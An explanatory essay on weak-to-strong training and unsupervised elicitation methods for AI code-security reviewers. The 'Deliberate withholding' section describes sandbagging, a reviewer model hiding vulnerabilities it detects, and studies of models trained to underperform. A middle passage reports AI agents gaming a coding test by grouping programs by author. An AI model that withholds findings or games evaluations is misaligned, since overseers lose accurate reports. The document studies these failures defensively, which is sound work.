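They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

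Suppose an old reviewer judges 60% of functions correctly, and a new model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. If the new model reaches 75% after training on the old reviewer's labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

A student can beat its teacher because it may already have a good concept of a vulnerability, and the labels only have to indicate that this is the concept to use. That could work well if the mistakes in the labels were random, but a weak supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. If the old reviewer approves every path check that lacks a slash, no training example shows the student that these checks are flawed, and a student that can predict the reviewer's mistakes will fit the labels best by repeating them.

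In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Rewarding GPT-4 for confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The methods did much worse at predicting which chat answers people prefer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also warn that their test may be too easy. The strong model's training data already included large amounts of human writing on the tasks, and a small model's errors may be harder to imitate than human errors. Such prior exposure probably helps more with well-known weaknesses, such as SQL injection, than with unfamiliar ones.

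*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the student's error. It concludes that the supervisor has to generalise well, and that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's mistakes. Without trustworthy labels, a team can't easily tell when to stop training.

By 2026, AI agents were improving these methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

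Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports results for the agents' two best methods on a task closer to security, judging whether programs were correct. The training problems ranged from easy to medium, and the test included harder ones.

| Task | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 94% | 75% |
| Checking code | 47% | Worse than the weak supervisor |

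The second method relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code than on maths. Training of this kind draws out knowledge the model already has, so it fails where the model knows little. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, another of the agents' better methods did not significantly improve judgements of chat answers.

The programs in the coding test came from several models, and the agents worked out how to group them by author and which authors were more often right. The researchers disqualified entries that did this. A security team could accidentally create the same shortcut if most of its vulnerable examples came from one model and most of its secure ones from another. Its reviewer could then score well by recognising which model wrote the code.

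### Deliberate withholding

The discussion so far has assumed that the model has no reason to hide anything. Developers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A sandbagging reviewer might detect a vulnerability and leave it out of its report.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a test in which one team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones. Changing the prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task did. The same training sometimes improved models that had not been trained to underperform.

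If these results carry over to code review, training on a few flaws confirmed by working attacks could be enough to restore a reviewer's performance. The training would be worth doing whether or not the reviewer had been withholding flaws, but a jump in recall wouldn't prove that it had, because an honest reviewer might have learned what kind of report the team wanted.

Training a model with easy, weak or no labels to report flaws may not always work. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold hard vulnerabilities, and it resisted several standard elicitation methods.

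### Contrast-consistent search

Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels. It relies on a property that a model's knowledge ought to have, such as consistency, and looks for something inside the model with that property. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe this way. Applied to code review, it would go as follows:

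1. For each function, ask "Is this function vulnerable?" and write out both answers, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and store the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations from every "No" text. This removes most of the difference that comes from the final word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each text's activations into a probability that the answer is true. Call the probabilities *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".

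The probe has no labels to match. Training instead minimises the average of this loss over all the functions:

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

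Swapping the two values, so that *p*⁺ is 0.2 and *p*⁻ is 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.05, so the loss doesn't show whether a high score means "vulnerable" or "secure". The researchers chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. This requires labels, but a handful of confirmed flaws would be enough.

Over ten datasets of questions, reviews and news topics, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the researchers put wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. None of the tasks involved code, and every dataset had equal numbers of each answer.

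*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss without detecting what the model knows. It can instead detect any yes-or-no property of the functions, such as whether they handle files. If *h* is 1 for functions with the property and 0 for the rest, a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A probe that detects file handling therefore has the same loss as a perfect vulnerability detector.

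This also happens in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of movie reviews, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of them separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic test, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Code contains opinions too, so if some functions have a comment such as "path checked, safe", a CCS probe might learn to detect the comment.

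### Internal coherence maximisation

A more recent method has the model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximisation. It gives a set of labels *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = *α* × Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*),

where *yᵢ* is the label of example *xᵢ*. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label from all the others. *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two.

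Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method searches:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others. The method can also return to examples it has already labelled.
3. Resolve any contradictions by changing labels.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

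The team then trains the model on the finished labels. The table compares the results with those from training on the benchmarks' own labels and from CCS.

| Task | Coherence labels | Provided labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which chat answer is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

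On the last task, people were right only 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that training on human labels would have missed. Anthropic also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, that assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it scored lower on maths and coding.

The method fails when nothing would lead the model to use the intended concept. In a test built so that the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

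*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) reports trouble reproducing the results. With the published code, label accuracy on the chat task rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. The search also took hours on four powerful processors, because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

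Much simpler methods came close to the published figures. One collects the model's own answers, removes contradictions and trains on the rest. But when the researchers used training sets more than ten times larger, correct labels added about 10 points of accuracy, while the label-free methods they tried added less, and mostly nothing.

### Four snippets with coherent, wrong labels

In the maths task, the contradiction count is useful because two different answers to one problem can't both be right. There are few such rules in security. For example, two different versions of `download` can both be secure or both be vulnerable. The method therefore relies mostly on mutual predictability, which doesn't depend on whether the labels are true.

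Take these four invented path checks:

```python
# A
if not resolved_path.startswith("/srv/files"):
    raise PermissionError("Path is outside the download folder")

# B
if not resolved_path.startswith("/srv/files/"):
    raise PermissionError("Path is outside the download folder")

# C
if not p.startswith("/srv/files"): raise PermissionError

# D
if not p.startswith("/srv/files/"): raise PermissionError
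```

A and C lack the slash and are vulnerable. A and B are tidy, with clear names and helpful error messages, while C and D are terse. Suppose the model detects style more readily than the slash. Given three labels that follow style, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a fourth label that also follows style. If the three labels follow security, the probability of a matching fourth is only 0.6, and if all three are "secure", the probability of another "secure" is 0.95.

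| Labelling | A | B | C | D | Sum of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By security | vulnerable | secure | vulnerable | secure | −2.04 |
| By style | secure | secure | vulnerable | vulnerable | −0.42 |
| All secure | secure | secure | secure | secure | −0.21 |

None of these labellings contains a contradiction, so the sum alone determines their ranking, and the correct labels rank last. The style labels look coherent but are right for only two of the four snippets, and a model trained on them would learn to report terse code.

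Adding the rule that exactly one of A and B is vulnerable, and exactly one of C and D, would exclude both wrong labellings in the table. It would still allow a labelling that calls both repaired versions vulnerable. A team also usually knows that such a rule holds only because it has the record of a fix, which already gives it the labels, and newly written code has neither a fix record nor labels.

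### Three harder tests

The standard benchmarks leave out several difficulties that real tasks are likely to have. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with those difficulties for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, a related probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and several prompting methods. One of these methods, bootstrapping, feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples, as a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation by training a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

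In the first test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two maths solutions, with irrelevant features added that might be more salient to a model than the truth. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. For most methods, it fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense, presumably because a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than grammar.

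Natural distractions harmed the results more. The researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead, even though the question was clear. When the question was which news comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

The second test used training sets with few or no bad examples. The part closest to code security used sequences of ten shell commands written by GPT-4o mini. In every sequence the model worked on an assigned task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The methods trained on unlabelled sets in which 50%, 1% or 0% of the sequences were malicious, then had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

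When only 1% or none of the sequences in a training set were malicious, no method that learned from it got an AUROC above 0.75. Results were already poor when half were malicious. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes the poor results to irrelevant features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a probe that relied on length learned nothing useful.

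The probe trained on number comparisons doesn't use the command sequences, so their balance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, the most encouraging result for easy labels on anything close to security. With the smaller model it reached 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data.

Even the 0.87 needs caution. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could gain some accuracy by recognising which model wrote the commands. Downloading malware is also much easier to notice than leaving out a slash.

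On maths solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well as usual when every training example was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

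relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

where "all scores" weights the two kinds of question equally. The result is 50% if both kinds get the same spread of scores, and it approaches 100% if the opinions all get middling ones. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that judged the maths well. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

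None of the methods was reliable on any of the three tests. To fix this, the researchers tried training a probe on the CCS loss and easy labels together, and combining many probes in the hope that at least some tracked the truth. These remedies helped in some cases. For example, a combination of PCA probes avoided sorting politicians' statements by political leaning, but it didn't solve the same problem with news comments. The study didn't cover weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the whole model, so those might do better.

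### Why subtle flaws in code are a hard case

Vulnerable code has all three difficulties. A missing slash is one character in a function whose purpose, length and style are all more noticeable. Even detectors trained with labels often learn surface patterns instead of the flaws, and *Security Is Relative* (2026) attributes their poor scores on PrimeVul to this. Training without labels does nothing to discourage a method from learning those patterns.

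Flaws are also rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, 2% were vulnerable, which is close to the 1% in the shell-command test. Labelling every change "secure" would be 98% accurate and perfectly coherent. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier to choose a more balanced training set. The automated reviewer in that example flagged 650 changes, 160 of them vulnerable. Combining those 650 with 650 of the changes it passed would give a set with about 163 vulnerable changes, or 12.5%. That is better than 2% but far from balanced, and nearly all of the 163 would be flaws the reviewer could already find.

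Many questions about code cannot be answered without more information. For example, whether a function is vulnerable can depend on its callers. A method that is as confident about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones will give a firm verdict even when that information is missing.

A team without labels can miss these failures because it has nothing to compare the results with. A small labelled test can expose the most likely one. The team could take 50 vulnerable-fixed pairs with working attacks and have each version rewritten in a tidy style and a terse one, like the four snippets above. It would then rerun the attacks to confirm that they still work on the vulnerable versions and fail on the fixed ones. If the trained model's reports change with the style but not with the fix, it has learned to respond to style instead of the flaw. A good result would apply only to the kinds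 of flaw in those 50 pairs.
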